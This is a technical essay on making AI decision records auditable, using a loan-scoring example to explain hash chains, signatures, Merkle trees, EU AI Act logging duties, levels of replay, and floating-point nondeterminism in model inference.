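- Policy checkability: a program can determine from the record whether the decision complied.
- Responsibility attribution: the record identifies everyone in the chain, from the clerk who entered the data to the reviewer who closed the case.
- Evidence integrity: an auditor can detect later changes to the record.

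A record can satisfy the first four of these and still fail the last if any administrator can edit it.

To show that keeping such records adds little delay, the researchers measured Aegis, their own tool, which intercepts an AI agent's tool calls, checks them against a policy and writes a protected record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than about 23 milliseconds extra. These figures include the policy check and a network round trip, so the logging alone takes less time. The researchers acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case, but even a delay ten times longer would hardly matter for a loan application. Aegis records which agent made a call but not everyone who delegated the task to it, so it covers responsibility only in part.

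### Logs written by hand and generated traces

In an ordinary program, a developer writes each log message by hand, next to the code it describes. The lender's code might log "score below 10, refer to a person". If a colleague lowers the cut-off to 9 and forgets to update the message, the log entry for an applicant who scores 8 will be true but name the wrong cut-off.

The compiler that Chen and colleagues describe generates the decision code and the trace entry from the same policy file, so changing the policy and recompiling it also changes the structure of the trace. As long as the compiler is correct, the trace cannot describe a different decision tree from the one that ran.

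A generated trace can still be incomplete. The sample entry that Chen and colleagues give contains the scores and the branch but not the thresholds or a policy version, so an auditor would have to find out separately which version was running.

A trace should come from the same source as the decision logic because it has to record what the program did, including its errors. With the mistyped weight, a generated trace would accurately record a score of 11 for B, and a monitor written from the policy document would have to reject that score.

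The decision record in *Brain API* scored 6.0 out of 6 on six audit questions, while an admission log scored 2.0. A record that scores this well can still have gaps. The system's own developer ran the comparison, which covered only ten decisions.

The most demanding question was whether an auditor could re-derive the decision from the record alone. This worked in all ten cases, but it only meant picking the highest-ranked candidate among those marked as having passed the policy. The re-derivation didn't repeat the policy check, so it would have missed a candidate wrongly marked as passing.

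The records also don't fully meet the system's own definition, which lists seven items. The prototype fully records three of them: the candidates, the rejected alternatives and the reason for the choice. It only partly records the request, the policy versions and the selected plan, and doesn't record the context at all. An incomplete record could get full marks, which suggests the questions were too easy.

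### What a recorded computation explains

Even a complete and accurate trace may not show why the program decided as it did. A trace of the lender's thresholds does, because they form a small decision tree. The program checks whether B's score is at least 10, finds that it isn't, then checks whether it is at least 7, finds that it is, and refers the application. Once the score is known, those two checks are the whole computation, and a reader can see which result would have to change for B to get the loan.

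A neural network can leave an equally complete trace. The lender could store the activations, the numbers that the network's units produced while processing B's file, and anyone could follow the arithmetic from inputs to outcome. But a large network produces a great many activations, and usually no single one represents the missed payment.

Summaries are easier to read but can mislead. A common choice is attention weights, which show how strongly some networks weighted each part of the input. Temel cites a demonstration by Jain and Wallace that these weights often fail to reflect what caused the output. For most purposes the lender would do better to store the inputs, the digest of the model's weights and the output. It can then recompute the activations if needed, provided a rerun gives the same numbers.

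A language model can write out its reasoning in plain English, but the explanation may leave out something that influenced the decision. Suppose the lender gives B's file to such a model, and it writes: "Refer, because of one missed payment and a short time in the job." The model generated this sentence as it generates any other text, one word or word fragment at a time, and nothing in that process ensures that the sentence mentions every influence on the outcome. If B's address also made a referral more likely, the explanation could omit the address and still be fluent and consistent with the file.

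The lender can test for this by changing only the address and running the model again several times. If the outcome changes while the stated reason stays the same, the explanation omitted a cause. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the explanation is complete, because it might omit a cause the lender didn't think to change.

A trace should therefore store the model's written reasoning as another output, not present it as the cause of the decision. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) makes a similar distinction in an earlier paper on NovaFabric. The recorder captures what crosses the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, such as model calls, tool calls and file changes. Seyedkazemi Ardebili doesn't claim that it reconstructs the model's internal reasoning.

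### A hash chain on three records

Suppose the lender decides three cases in a row: A, B and a new applicant, C, who has B's income and years in the job but two missed payments. C scores 5, so the program declines the application. The lender links the three records with

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{record}_i),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short digest. Real systems often use SHA-256, whose digests are 256 bits long. To keep the arithmetic visible, let each record consist only of the score $r$, start from $h_0 = 1$, and use the toy function

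$$H(h, r) = (10h + 7r) \bmod 97,$$

which is the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Record | Score | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 10 × 1 + 7 × 14 = 108 | 11 |
| B | 9 | 10 × 11 + 7 × 9 = 173 | 76 |
| C | 5 | 10 × 76 + 7 × 5 = 795 | 19 |

Now somebody changes B's score to 11 to justify a loan. An auditor who recomputes B's digest gets 90, which doesn't match the stored 76. If the forger replaces the 76 with 90, the mismatch moves to C, whose stored digest is 19 but should now be 62. Deleting B's record would make C's digest 48, and swapping B and C would make the final digest 58.

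A forger could easily find a different record with the same digest under the toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. The program also has to write every record in one fixed format before hashing it, because the same fields in a different order would give a different digest.

The chain does not reveal whether records have been removed from the end of the log. If somebody removes C's record, the log ends at 76 and every remaining link is correct. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) acknowledges this limit in the audit log of its privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a shared screen. That log's chain detects changes to the remaining entries, but not the removal of the last ones.

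The chain also doesn't reveal events that nobody logged. If a clerk approved a friend's loan outside the program, the digests would still be 11, 76 and 19.

A dishonest lender can also rebuild the whole chain. It changes B's score to 11, recomputes the later digests and presents a log that ends in 62. Every link is correct, so only an outsider who wrote down 19 beforehand can detect the forgery. The lender therefore has to regularly give the latest digest to somebody it doesn't control.

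### Signatures, timestamps and Merkle trees

The lender signs a digest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key's holder signed exactly that value. A clerk without the secret key can no longer rebuild the chain unnoticed, but the lender still can. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that whoever holds the secret key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it.

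The auditor also needs to get the public key from a source other than the records. NovaFabric's export for auditors includes the key needed to check its signatures. Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains in the technical report that a successful check with that key shows only that the export is internally consistent. To learn who signed it, the auditor must already know which key to expect.

An outside timestamp limits how long the lender has to rewrite its log. The lender sends the digest 19 to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed statement that this digest existed at that moment. If the lender later presents a chain that ends in 62, it cannot get a timestamp from the earlier date for that digest. A timestamp doesn't protect against changes made before the authority issued it. *Auditable Agents* makes the same point about signatures: signing a record in June doesn't show that nobody changed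 it in April.

A Merkle tree lets an outsider check one record without reading the others. The program hashes each record, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats this until a single digest, the root, remains. With a fourth applicant, D, and with lower-case letters for the digests of the four records,

$$\text{root} = H(H(a, b), H(c, d)).$$

To show that B's record is in the log, the lender gives the auditor the record, $a$ and $H(c, d)$. The auditor computes $b$, then $H(a, b)$, then the root, and compares the result with the root the lender published earlier. For 10,000 records, the proof needs about 14 digests. With a simple chain, the auditor would have to process every later record.

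Another short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's log unchanged. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can therefore detect whether any of yesterday's records have been cut from the end of the log. The lender could still show one root to the auditor and a different one to the regulator. NovaFabric counters this by having independent witnesses sign each root.

None of these methods makes a log complete. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric, verification rejected all three kinds of tampering he tried, and the recorder captured every expected model call. But across ten test scenarios, the records contained on average only 65% of the expected types of evidence, because the software doesn't yet capture some kinds of event. No independent party had tried the procedure intended for auditors.

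Records can also go missing when a recorder is designed to keep the agent running. NovaFabric, for example, drops or summarises events when its local storage is full. The lender could instead release no decision until the trace is safely stored, but a full disk would then stop all lending until somebody fixed it. That still seems better for loans, because applicants can usually wait and the lender may never be able to replace a missing trace.

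### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, including the period of each use and the people who verified a match. It leaves the choice of fields open for credit scoring. The article doesn't mention hash chains or signatures.

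Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A lender that builds its own scoring system is both. Other laws can change the period, and banks keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires.

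These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter with an original start date of 2 August 2026. It covers only certain high-risk systems, so it is unclear how far an applicant could rely on it before the classification rules apply.

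The lender's hand-coded formula may fall outside the Act, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If the lender instead used a neural network trained on past loans, the Act would apply.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to both. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that a person in her position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result could be sufficient.

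The lender could explain to applicant C that, with one missed payment instead of two, C would have scored 9 and been referred. It can work this out only if the trace preserves C's inputs and the cut-offs in force. If the lender objects that its method is a trade secret, it must disclose the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much C may see.

### Keeping traces without keeping everything

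Storage costs the lender very little. Temel estimates 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision for a robot's full trace. At 5 kilobytes each, 10,000 applications a month would take up 50 megabytes. But Temel estimates that 100,000 robots, each making ten decisions a second, would produce more than 30 petabytes over six months, before compression. The proposed remedy is to keep full detail for 24 hours, and after that only for flagged decisions. If a routine decision turns out to matter a month later, investigators may have only a summary.

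Privacy is the harder problem for the lender. B's trace contains an income band, a payment history and an employment record. The GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary, but B might challenge the referral years later. If the lender deletes the trace early, it may be unable to defend its decision, but if it keeps everything, a data breach would expose more personal data.

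The lender can log only digests of the inputs and keep the data in a separate store with its own deletion dates. PerceptFence's audit log similarly records the filter's actions and digests of the content. With data as simple as B's, however, a plain digest hides almost nothing. Ten income bands, ten possible counts of missed payments and 40 possible values for years employed give 4,000 combinations. A computer can hash all of them in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The lender should therefore add a long random value to each applicant's data before hashing it, and store that value with the data.

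Another option is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and delete the key when the data must be erased. The encrypted text stays in the log, so the hash chain still verifies, but nobody can read it. NovaFabric offers this as an experimental feature, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that it covers only data the software encrypted when capturing it. A legal hold, which is an instruction to preserve evidence for a dispute, takes precedence over erasure. In the current version, a single active hold postpones every erasure, even for people unconnected to the dispute.

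Deleting B's key also makes fields that an auditor needs unreadable. The auditor could still confirm that nobody had altered the encrypted record, but could no longer recompute the score from B's inputs to check that 9 was correct. The lender should therefore base the deletion date on how long B has to bring a claim, which may be much longer than the six-month minimum.

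## What it means for a decision to replay identically

Suppose B asks the lender to rerun the March decision and show that it is still a referral. The lender could look up the recorded score of 9 in the old threshold policy. Or it could load the old software, reprocess B's documents and compare every number with those it saved in March. People call both a replay, but a match shows much less in the first case because the lender hasn't checked how the score was computed.

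A replay can recompute all of a decision or only part of it before comparing the result with the record. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, therefore wants every replay result to identify the conditions repeated and the things compared. Let $x$ be the recorded inputs, $r$ the recorded result, $g$ the part of the system that runs again, and $\phi$ a function that picks out what to compare, such as the label alone. The replay matches if

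$$\phi(g(x)) = \phi(r).$$

In software, "replay" doesn't always mean running a decision again and getting the same result. The agent recorder NovaFabric has five replay modes, and three of them run nothing. Its "exact" mode only reports whether a run qualifies for exact replay, by checking for a deterministic software environment and a seed on every call. Passing this check doesn't show that any number came out the same. Seyedkazemi Ardebili does not claim byte-exact replay for models on other companies' servers, because those models change over time.

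### Four levels of replay

The lender's formula is too simple to show how the levels differ, so suppose a neural network now estimates each applicant's annual income from their payslip. The lender's code converts the estimate to an income band, requests the number of missed payments from a credit bureau, and applies the formula and cut-offs as before. For applicant B, the network estimated €31,482.17, which is in band 3 (€30,000 to €39,999), and the bureau reported one missed payment.

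| Level | What runs again | What the lender must have stored | What a match can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule replay | The cut-offs, applied to the recorded score | Score, threshold policy, outcome | A wrong score in the same bracket |
| Recorded-response replay | All the lender's own code | Also the other inputs, the code, and each answer from the network and the bureau | A network that would now answer differently |
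| Label replay | The network as well | Also the payslip and the network's weights | A different estimate that leads to the same outcome |
| Bitwise replay | The same as in label replay | Also every number to compare, and the exact software and hardware setup | A wrong rule or a false input |

Rule replay takes almost no computation, and it would catch a clerk who had changed B's referral to an approval. It would miss a change to the recorded score from 9 to 8, because the cut-offs give a referral for both scores. Recorded-response replay would catch that change because it recomputes the score of 9 from the stored answers.

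Label replay tests the network too, but only through its effect on the outcome. If the network now estimated €38,900, B would still be in band 3, score 9 and get a referral. The replay would match even though the estimate had moved by more than €7,000, and a shift that large could change the outcome for an applicant near the edge of a band. Bitwise replay would catch the shift, but it would also fail over a difference of a millionth of a cent, which can arise just from running the same network on different hardware.

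Checking whether an AI agent's decision replays identically also means comparing its tool calls, because agents choose which tools to call and two runs can reach the same decision through different ones. Khatchadourian compared repeated runs on synthetic financial tasks. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, handled 50 cases of faulty data three times each. All three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases, but they called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. For one trade with a negative price, every run ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that escalates a problem to a person.

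Even the agreement on "quarantine" may not reflect the model's own decisions. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer, it filled in the last label on its list, which for this task was "quarantine". The records don't show which labels came from the model. The opposite mismatch also occurred when another model, GPT-OSS 20B, called the same tools in the same order in three cases but reached different decisions. A careful replay therefore has to compare both the decision and the sequence of tool calls.

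### Serving stored answers from an event log

Recorded-response replay needs a way to match each new request with the right stored answer. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes a system for AI agents, ActiveGraph, that does this with an event log, a list of everything that happened, to which programs can only add. It works as follows:

1. Before the program calls a model, ActiveGraph hashes the complete request, including the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. For a tool call, it uses the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.
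2. On the original run, the call goes out and ActiveGraph logs the response under that hash.
3. On replay, the program's code runs again. When it makes a request with a hash already in the log, ActiveGraph serves the stored response and makes no new call.
4. In strict mode, ActiveGraph compares each new event with the recorded one and stops with an error at the first difference.

Permissive mode, the default for loading an old run, reads the events from the log without comparing them with fresh ones. If someone has edited a prompt, its hash no longer matches, so ActiveGraph calls the model again and logs the answer as part of a new run.

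Strict replay can expose undeclared inputs. Suppose the lender's code calculates B's years in the job from a starting date of 20 March and the computer's clock. On 12 March, B has completed two years and scores 9. On 25 March, the same code counts three years, so B scores 9 − 4 + 6 = 11 and gets the loan. Permissive replay would load the recorded 2 and would not detect the change, whereas strict replay would stop at the event where 2 became 3. Nakajima's rules therefore require code to take the time from the recorded event and prohibit it from reading the clock or generating random numbers directly. ActiveGraph doesn't check this in advance, so code that breaks the rule runs normally until somebody replays it.

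Nakajima overstates what a successful strict replay shows by calling it proof that the run is reproducible. If the lender had replayed B's case on 13 March, the clock would still have given two years, and the replay would have passed despite the hidden dependency. Replaying the case with the clock set to several dates would be a better test. Nakajima is more careful about the model, limiting the guarantee to rebuilding a run from its log and acknowledging that a live model may well answer differently.

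Another way to match requests is by position. Chronicle, a testing tool (Chawla and Koul, 2026), returns the first recorded answer to the first call of a given function, the second to the second, and so on. It raises an error if the number of calls changes, but not if only their order does. If the lender's code used to query the bureau about B and then about B's guarantor, and a new version reverses the order, the replay would use the guarantor's payment history for B. Matching by hash avoids this because the name is part of the hashed request.

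Either method needs the answers themselves. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that by default keeps only hashes of its prompts and responses, to limit the data it holds. The hashes can offer evidence of what the tool sent and received, but a replay would have no response to serve.

### Which differences should count

Someone has to decide which bytes belong in a bitwise comparison. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, had to solve this problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Liu trained small networks on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part arm, and then combined rules extracted from their behaviour into a single policy. A record of that policy's decisions passes the audit only if it meets three conditions:

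- Rerunning the simulator from the recorded seed with the recorded actions gives exactly the same states, rewards and end-of-episode flags, compared as 32-bit numbers.
- Every decision leads back to a rule in the stated source, and that rule recommends the action taken.
- The hash chain recomputes correctly.

Liu's simulator checks covered about 2.9 million recorded steps, and every step matched. An earlier version of the verifier compared only summary statistics, which can agree even when individual steps differ. The current check is exact, but it supplies the recorded actions instead of running the network. It therefore shows that the simulator responds to each action as recorded, but not that the network would choose the same action again.

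Liu also hashed every training update to test whether two runs had trained identically. The first version included a counter and a descriptive label that didn't affect training, so runs with identical updates got different hashes. Liu fixed this by hashing only the step number, a digest of the gradient (the computed direction of the update) and digests of the weights before and after. The lender would make the same mistake if it hashed a field such as "run by: audit team" along with B's result, because every audit would fail.

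The opposite mistake is to leave too much out of the comparison. If the lender removed the income estimate because it kept changing, more replays would match, but the test would no longer detect changes in that estimate. Khatchadourian warns against discarding fields just to raise an agreement score.

The data also need one fixed format, as do the records in a hash chain. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) requires bitwise replay for a system that prices the risk of AI agents' actions, and it requires that logically equal states always produce the same bytes before hashing.

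### Rechecking the record in a fresh process

An auditor can check a lot about a decision without rerunning it. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that answer questions and cite sources. Each claim comes with a receipt that ties it to its exact position in the answer, the cited passage and the sequence of events that produced it. Without this link, someone could attach a genuine citation from one run to a claim from another.

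A fresh process checks a receipt without running the agent. It loads the saved files and recomputes two digests, one of the whole bundle and one of the ordered events. It extracts the claim from the recorded answer at the stored position, rereads the cited passage, and recomputes the digest that links them. It then compares its verdict with the stored one. In a test, the complete set of checks detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions between claims, runs and sources.

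Hu and colleagues distinguish checking a run's saved files from an execution rerun, in which the agent does the task again and a program compares the digests of the two event sequences. Checking the files took 1.31 milliseconds per run, while the rerun took 16.88 seconds. At those speeds, a lender with 10,000 decisions a month could recheck all the records in 13 seconds but would need almost two days to rerun the decisions one after another, so it could recheck every record and rerun a random sample.

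### Deciding again under present conditions

Suppose the lender lowered its approval cut-off from 10 to 9 in June. Replaying B's March decision with the old cut-offs gives a referral, while deciding again with the new ones gives B the loan. Both results are correct, but only the referral can be used to check whether the lender followed its rules in March. B would need the new decision to know whether to reapply.

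Fatmi (2026) gives a worked example from *Faramesh*, a system that authorises the actions of AI agents. An agent wants to send an email, and the system defers the request to a person. If the action, policy and state are the same on replay, the system defers it again. If someone has tightened the policy or the state has changed, the system denies the same request. An auditor can tell these results apart using a record of the policy version and a digest of the state.

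Some software uses "replay" to mean making a decision again. The project page for *auditable*, an open-source tool for tracking agents' decisions, describes an agent that approved a $2,083.20 payment when the budget covered it. Six days later, the budget no longer covers it. The tool "replays" the decision against the live budget, gets a different answer and reverses the payment. The reversal may be useful to the company, but it doesn't show that the original approval was a mistake. A faithful replay would use the original budget and approve the payment again.

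### Changing one thing at a time

A counterfactual replay deliberately changes one condition and keeps the rest as they were. If the lender changes B's missed payments, it only has to apply the formula again. If it changes the payslip, it has to run the network again because the stored income estimate no longer applies.

Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues (2026) call this limit the replay boundary in *RagHarnessDebugger*. Their system classifies whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a statement. It produces an initial answer and considers replacements, but a veto restores the initial answer if a model's independent reading disagrees with the replacement. Because the system had recorded the rejected replacements, Dechtiar and colleagues could switch off the veto and recompute the final answers without calling a model.

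In 800 development runs, the veto stopped 40 of the 46 replacements that would have made a correct answer wrong. It also blocked 25 of the 40 that would have corrected a wrong answer. The net gain was 15 correct answers, but an accuracy figure alone would not have shown how many good corrections the veto blocked.

Developers can also change the code before replaying a run. In one of Chawla and Koul's test cases, an agent should have sold about $1,000 of shares, but the trading tool read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. To test a repaired tool, Chronicle serves the model's recorded request and runs the new trading code on it, and the new code blocks the sale. If Chronicle also served the tool's recorded answer, the new code would never run, and the test would report the bad sale even if the repair worked. Chawla and Koul found the same problem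 in all six of their test cases. They wrote the cases, repairs and tests together and used simulated models, so the results show that the method works but not how many faults it would find in practice.

When testing a change requires running a live model, ordinary variation between runs can look like an effect of the change. If B's unchanged file produces "approve" in one run out of ten, a single switch from "refer" to "approve" after the lender changes the address is weak evidence that the address mattered. The lender has to run both versions of the file many times and compare how often each answer appears.

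### Finding out why a replay failed

Suppose the lender replays B's referral and gets an approval. It can narrow down the cause in this order:

1. Recompute the hash chain, because an altered record would also cause a mismatch.
2. Compare the digests of the code, weights and threshold policy with those in the trace. If somebody used the June cut-offs by mistake, restoring the March version will bring back the referral.
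3. Replay the case several times with the correct artefacts. If every run gives the same wrong result, look for an input that the trace lacks, such as the date, or for software that nobody pinned to a version. The first event that differs in a strict replay is the place to start.
4. If the runs differ from one another, fix the clock and serve stored answers for all outside calls. Any variation that remains comes from the computation itself.

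*Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts a decision's dependencies into three kinds, which helps with the repair. The lender can rerun deterministic code. It can save a copy of other dependencies, such as the bureau's answer, and use that copy in the replay. It cannot replay a nondeterministic dependency that nobody captured. If the lender didn't save the bureau's answer in March and the bureau has since updated its file, the lender can fix its recorder for future cases, but it may never be able to replay B's case.

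If none of these steps explains the approval, the recorded referral may not have come from the program. A clerk might have entered it by hand.

### What a match leaves open

A match shows that the artefact produced the recorded result again from the recorded inputs, at the level of detail compared. One match is weak evidence that it always will. Khatchadourian considers a system that gives one label 90% of the time and another 10%. Three independent runs all agree with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3$, or 73%, and eight runs with probability 43%. By the same calculation, two runs agree 82% of the time, so a single rerun would usually miss the inconsistency.

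B's replay also tests only the code that B's file reaches, so however often it is run, it can't reveal a fault that affects only applicants with five missed payments. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to their repaired tools to see which ones their tests would detect. For 110 of them, no test built from the same recordings could have detected the change, because it either affected code that the recorded input never reached or didn't alter the decision on that input.

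A match also doesn't show that the decision was good. Liu's simulator checks matched on every step of the arm-swinging task, although all eight trained networks got the lowest possible score when tested on it. The lender's mistyped weight would produce the same wrong score on every replay.

A replay reproduces false inputs as faithfully as true ones. Hu and colleagues' verifier rejected all 144 attempts to tamper with the structure of a receipt, but it accepted all 16 claims that the cited passage didn't really support but that shared enough words with it to pass a simple overlap test. Their guarantee also holds only if the recorder was honest during the run. If the lender had falsely recorded a second missed payment for B, the program would have declined the application, and every replay would produce the same result. To detect the false entry, an auditor would need the credit bureau's own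 copy of the answer it sent in March.

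## Why the same model can give different numbers

A rerun can produce a different score even if the lender has fixed the clock, stored every outside answer and pinned the weights and code. Computers round most calculations, and the rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic. That order can change with the server's load, chip and software.

### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. As a result, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that in Python, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. The first calculation loses the 0.1 because 1e20, a 1 followed by 20 zeros,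 is so large that it has no digit left for tenths. In another test, the researchers took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a neural network. The network's last step scores a new applicant, E, by adding 10.0, 0.02, 0.04 and −0.04. To make the rounding easy to see, assume the computer keeps only three significant digits.

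| Order | Calculation | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 10.0 + 0.02 → 10.0, then 10.0 + 0.04 → 10.0, then 10.0 − 0.04 = 9.96 | 9.96 | Refer |
| In two pairs | 10.0 + 0.02 → 10.0 and 0.04 − 0.04 = 0, then 10.0 + 0 = 10.0 | 10.0 | Approve |

The exact total is 10.02, so E should get the loan. The lender's old formula never had this problem because it added small whole numbers, which computers add exactly.

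Real formats differ in how much they round. FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, keeps about seven significant digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in large models, keeps only two or three.

### Which decisions can flip

A classifier's outcome changes only if the rounding error carries the score across a cut-off. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, write $s$ for the reference score, $t$ for the threshold and $\delta$ for the error. A flip requires

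$$|s - t| \le |\delta|.$$

Applicant E's exact score is 0.02 above the cut-off, and adding the numbers one after another produces an error of 0.06, so E's outcome can change. Applicant A scored 14, which is too far from the cut-off for this error to change the outcome.

Zhang and Chu measured how often this happens on public data, including California mortgage applications. They ran a 4-billion-parameter language model as a classifier on several graphics chips (GPUs). With strict FP32 arithmetic, none of the 204,204 decisions differed from the 64-bit reference. TF32, a faster setting that rounds numbers to about three digits before multiplying them, flipped 41 decisions on one NVIDIA GPU and 39 on another, or about one in 5,000 on each. By the overlap they report, only 22 cases flipped on both GPUs, so a borderline applicant's outcome could depend on which GPU processed the application.

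Less precise number formats can change the decisions for many more people. When Zhang and Chu ran a larger model in an 8-bit configuration, it selected 54% of people in an employment task instead of 45%. It also passed a fairness test by sex that the FP32 version had failed, although the change was within sampling error. The 8-bit configuration rounds the weights as well as the arithmetic, so the lender should treat it as a different model.

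Text generators are much more fragile. Each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token can change everything after it. If each token changes with probability $p$, an answer of $L$ tokens diverges somewhere with probability $1-(1-p)^L$. If $p$ is 0.001, a one-token label changes 0.1% of the time, but a 1,000-token answer changes 63% of the time. A lender whose model writes out its reasoning before giving a label faces the higher risk.

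Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran language models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. For one reasoning model, more than 90% of the answers to a set of maths problems diverged in BF16, and 2.2% did in FP32. On a competition test, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups in BF16 and zero in FP32. That test has only 30 questions, so one answer changes the score by more than 3 points. On the larger set of maths problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point.

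The margin rule is also less reassuring when a program both generates and ranks the candidates. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, is one such program. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports that moving it to a different type of chip changed the top-ranked candidate in 18% to 22% of predictions, sometimes even when the original winner had a large lead.

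### Seeds, parallel sums and server load

Deliberate randomness is the easiest cause to remove. Language models usually pick each token at random, weighted by probability, and reusing a recorded seed makes the random draws repeatable. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes the randomness, because the model then always takes the most probable token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed fixes only the sampling and does not remove numerical differences. The software also has to tie the seed to the request. If it ties the seed to a position in the queue, another customer's request can change which random number the lender's request receives.

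Thinking Machines Lab argues that the timing of parallel computations is not the main cause of the remaining differences, although it is a common explanation. A GPU splits a long sum among many cores, and if each core adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which cores finish first. Yuan and colleagues, whom the lab quotes, attribute the order to thread scheduling. But a language model normally doesn't need this kind of addition to turn an input into an output. When the lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was bitwise identical.

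They found that the main cause is how many requests the server handles at once. To save time, a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. The GPU routines that do the arithmetic (programmers call them kernels) divide the work differently for different batch sizes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a chip that has two cores and must add four numbers per request:

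- If one request arrives, the routine gives each core a pair of numbers and then adds the two results, so that neither core is idle.
- If four requests arrive, each core can handle whole requests, so it adds each request's four numbers one after another.

These are the two orders in E's table. If E applies at night, when the server is quiet, the score is 10.0 and E gets the loan. At noon, with three other applications in the batch, the score is 9.96 and E gets a referral. No data from the other applications enters E's calculation. The server would give the same results if the same four applications arrived together again, but E can't control who else applies.

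Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, using a temperature of zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

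The remedy is batch invariance, which means that a request gets the same bits whatever else is in its batch. Three operations in these models add up long lists of numbers, and Thinking Machines Lab gave each one an order that doesn't depend on batch size:

1. Normalisation, which rescales numbers, always uses the same way of dividing the sum.
2. Matrix multiplication uses one routine for all batch sizes. This was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library, which picks the fastest routine for each size.
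3. Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, splits its list into pieces of fixed size. A list of 1,000 entries becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of four pieces of 250 on one occasion and some other division on the next.

With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical. To measure the slowdown, the researchers timed a smaller model writing 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. Standard software took 26 seconds, their first deterministic version took 55, and a version with better attention code took 42. They had made little effort to optimise the deterministic code.

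### Software versions, chips and device counts

Batch invariance on one machine doesn't guarantee the same numbers on another machine, or after the lender changes a library, a chip or the number of chips.

The difference can also come from a library outside the neural network, such as an image decoder. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) describes a test of one image classifier on several brands of phone. Results from the Huawei and Xiaomi phones matched each other but differed from those of the Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones. The researchers suspected the software that decodes JPEG images, and the differences disappeared when they used PNG files instead. The lender's income network reads payslips, so a new image decoder could change its estimates.

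A default setting can also change the arithmetic. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports on five image and text classifiers. Changing the batch size, the number of threads or the version of a common library flipped no decisions, and neither did 34 conversions to other software in strict FP32. But NVIDIA's conversion tool allows TF32 by default, and with that setting it flipped 9 of one classifier's 7,854 decisions. An engineer who had asked for FP32 might not know that the tool had used TF32.

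Some software chooses its routines by timing several and keeping the fastest. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran such a search twice on the same GPU. The second search picked a different routine for one of the nine matrix shapes tested. Across three types of GPU, the search picked the same routine for only three of the nine shapes.

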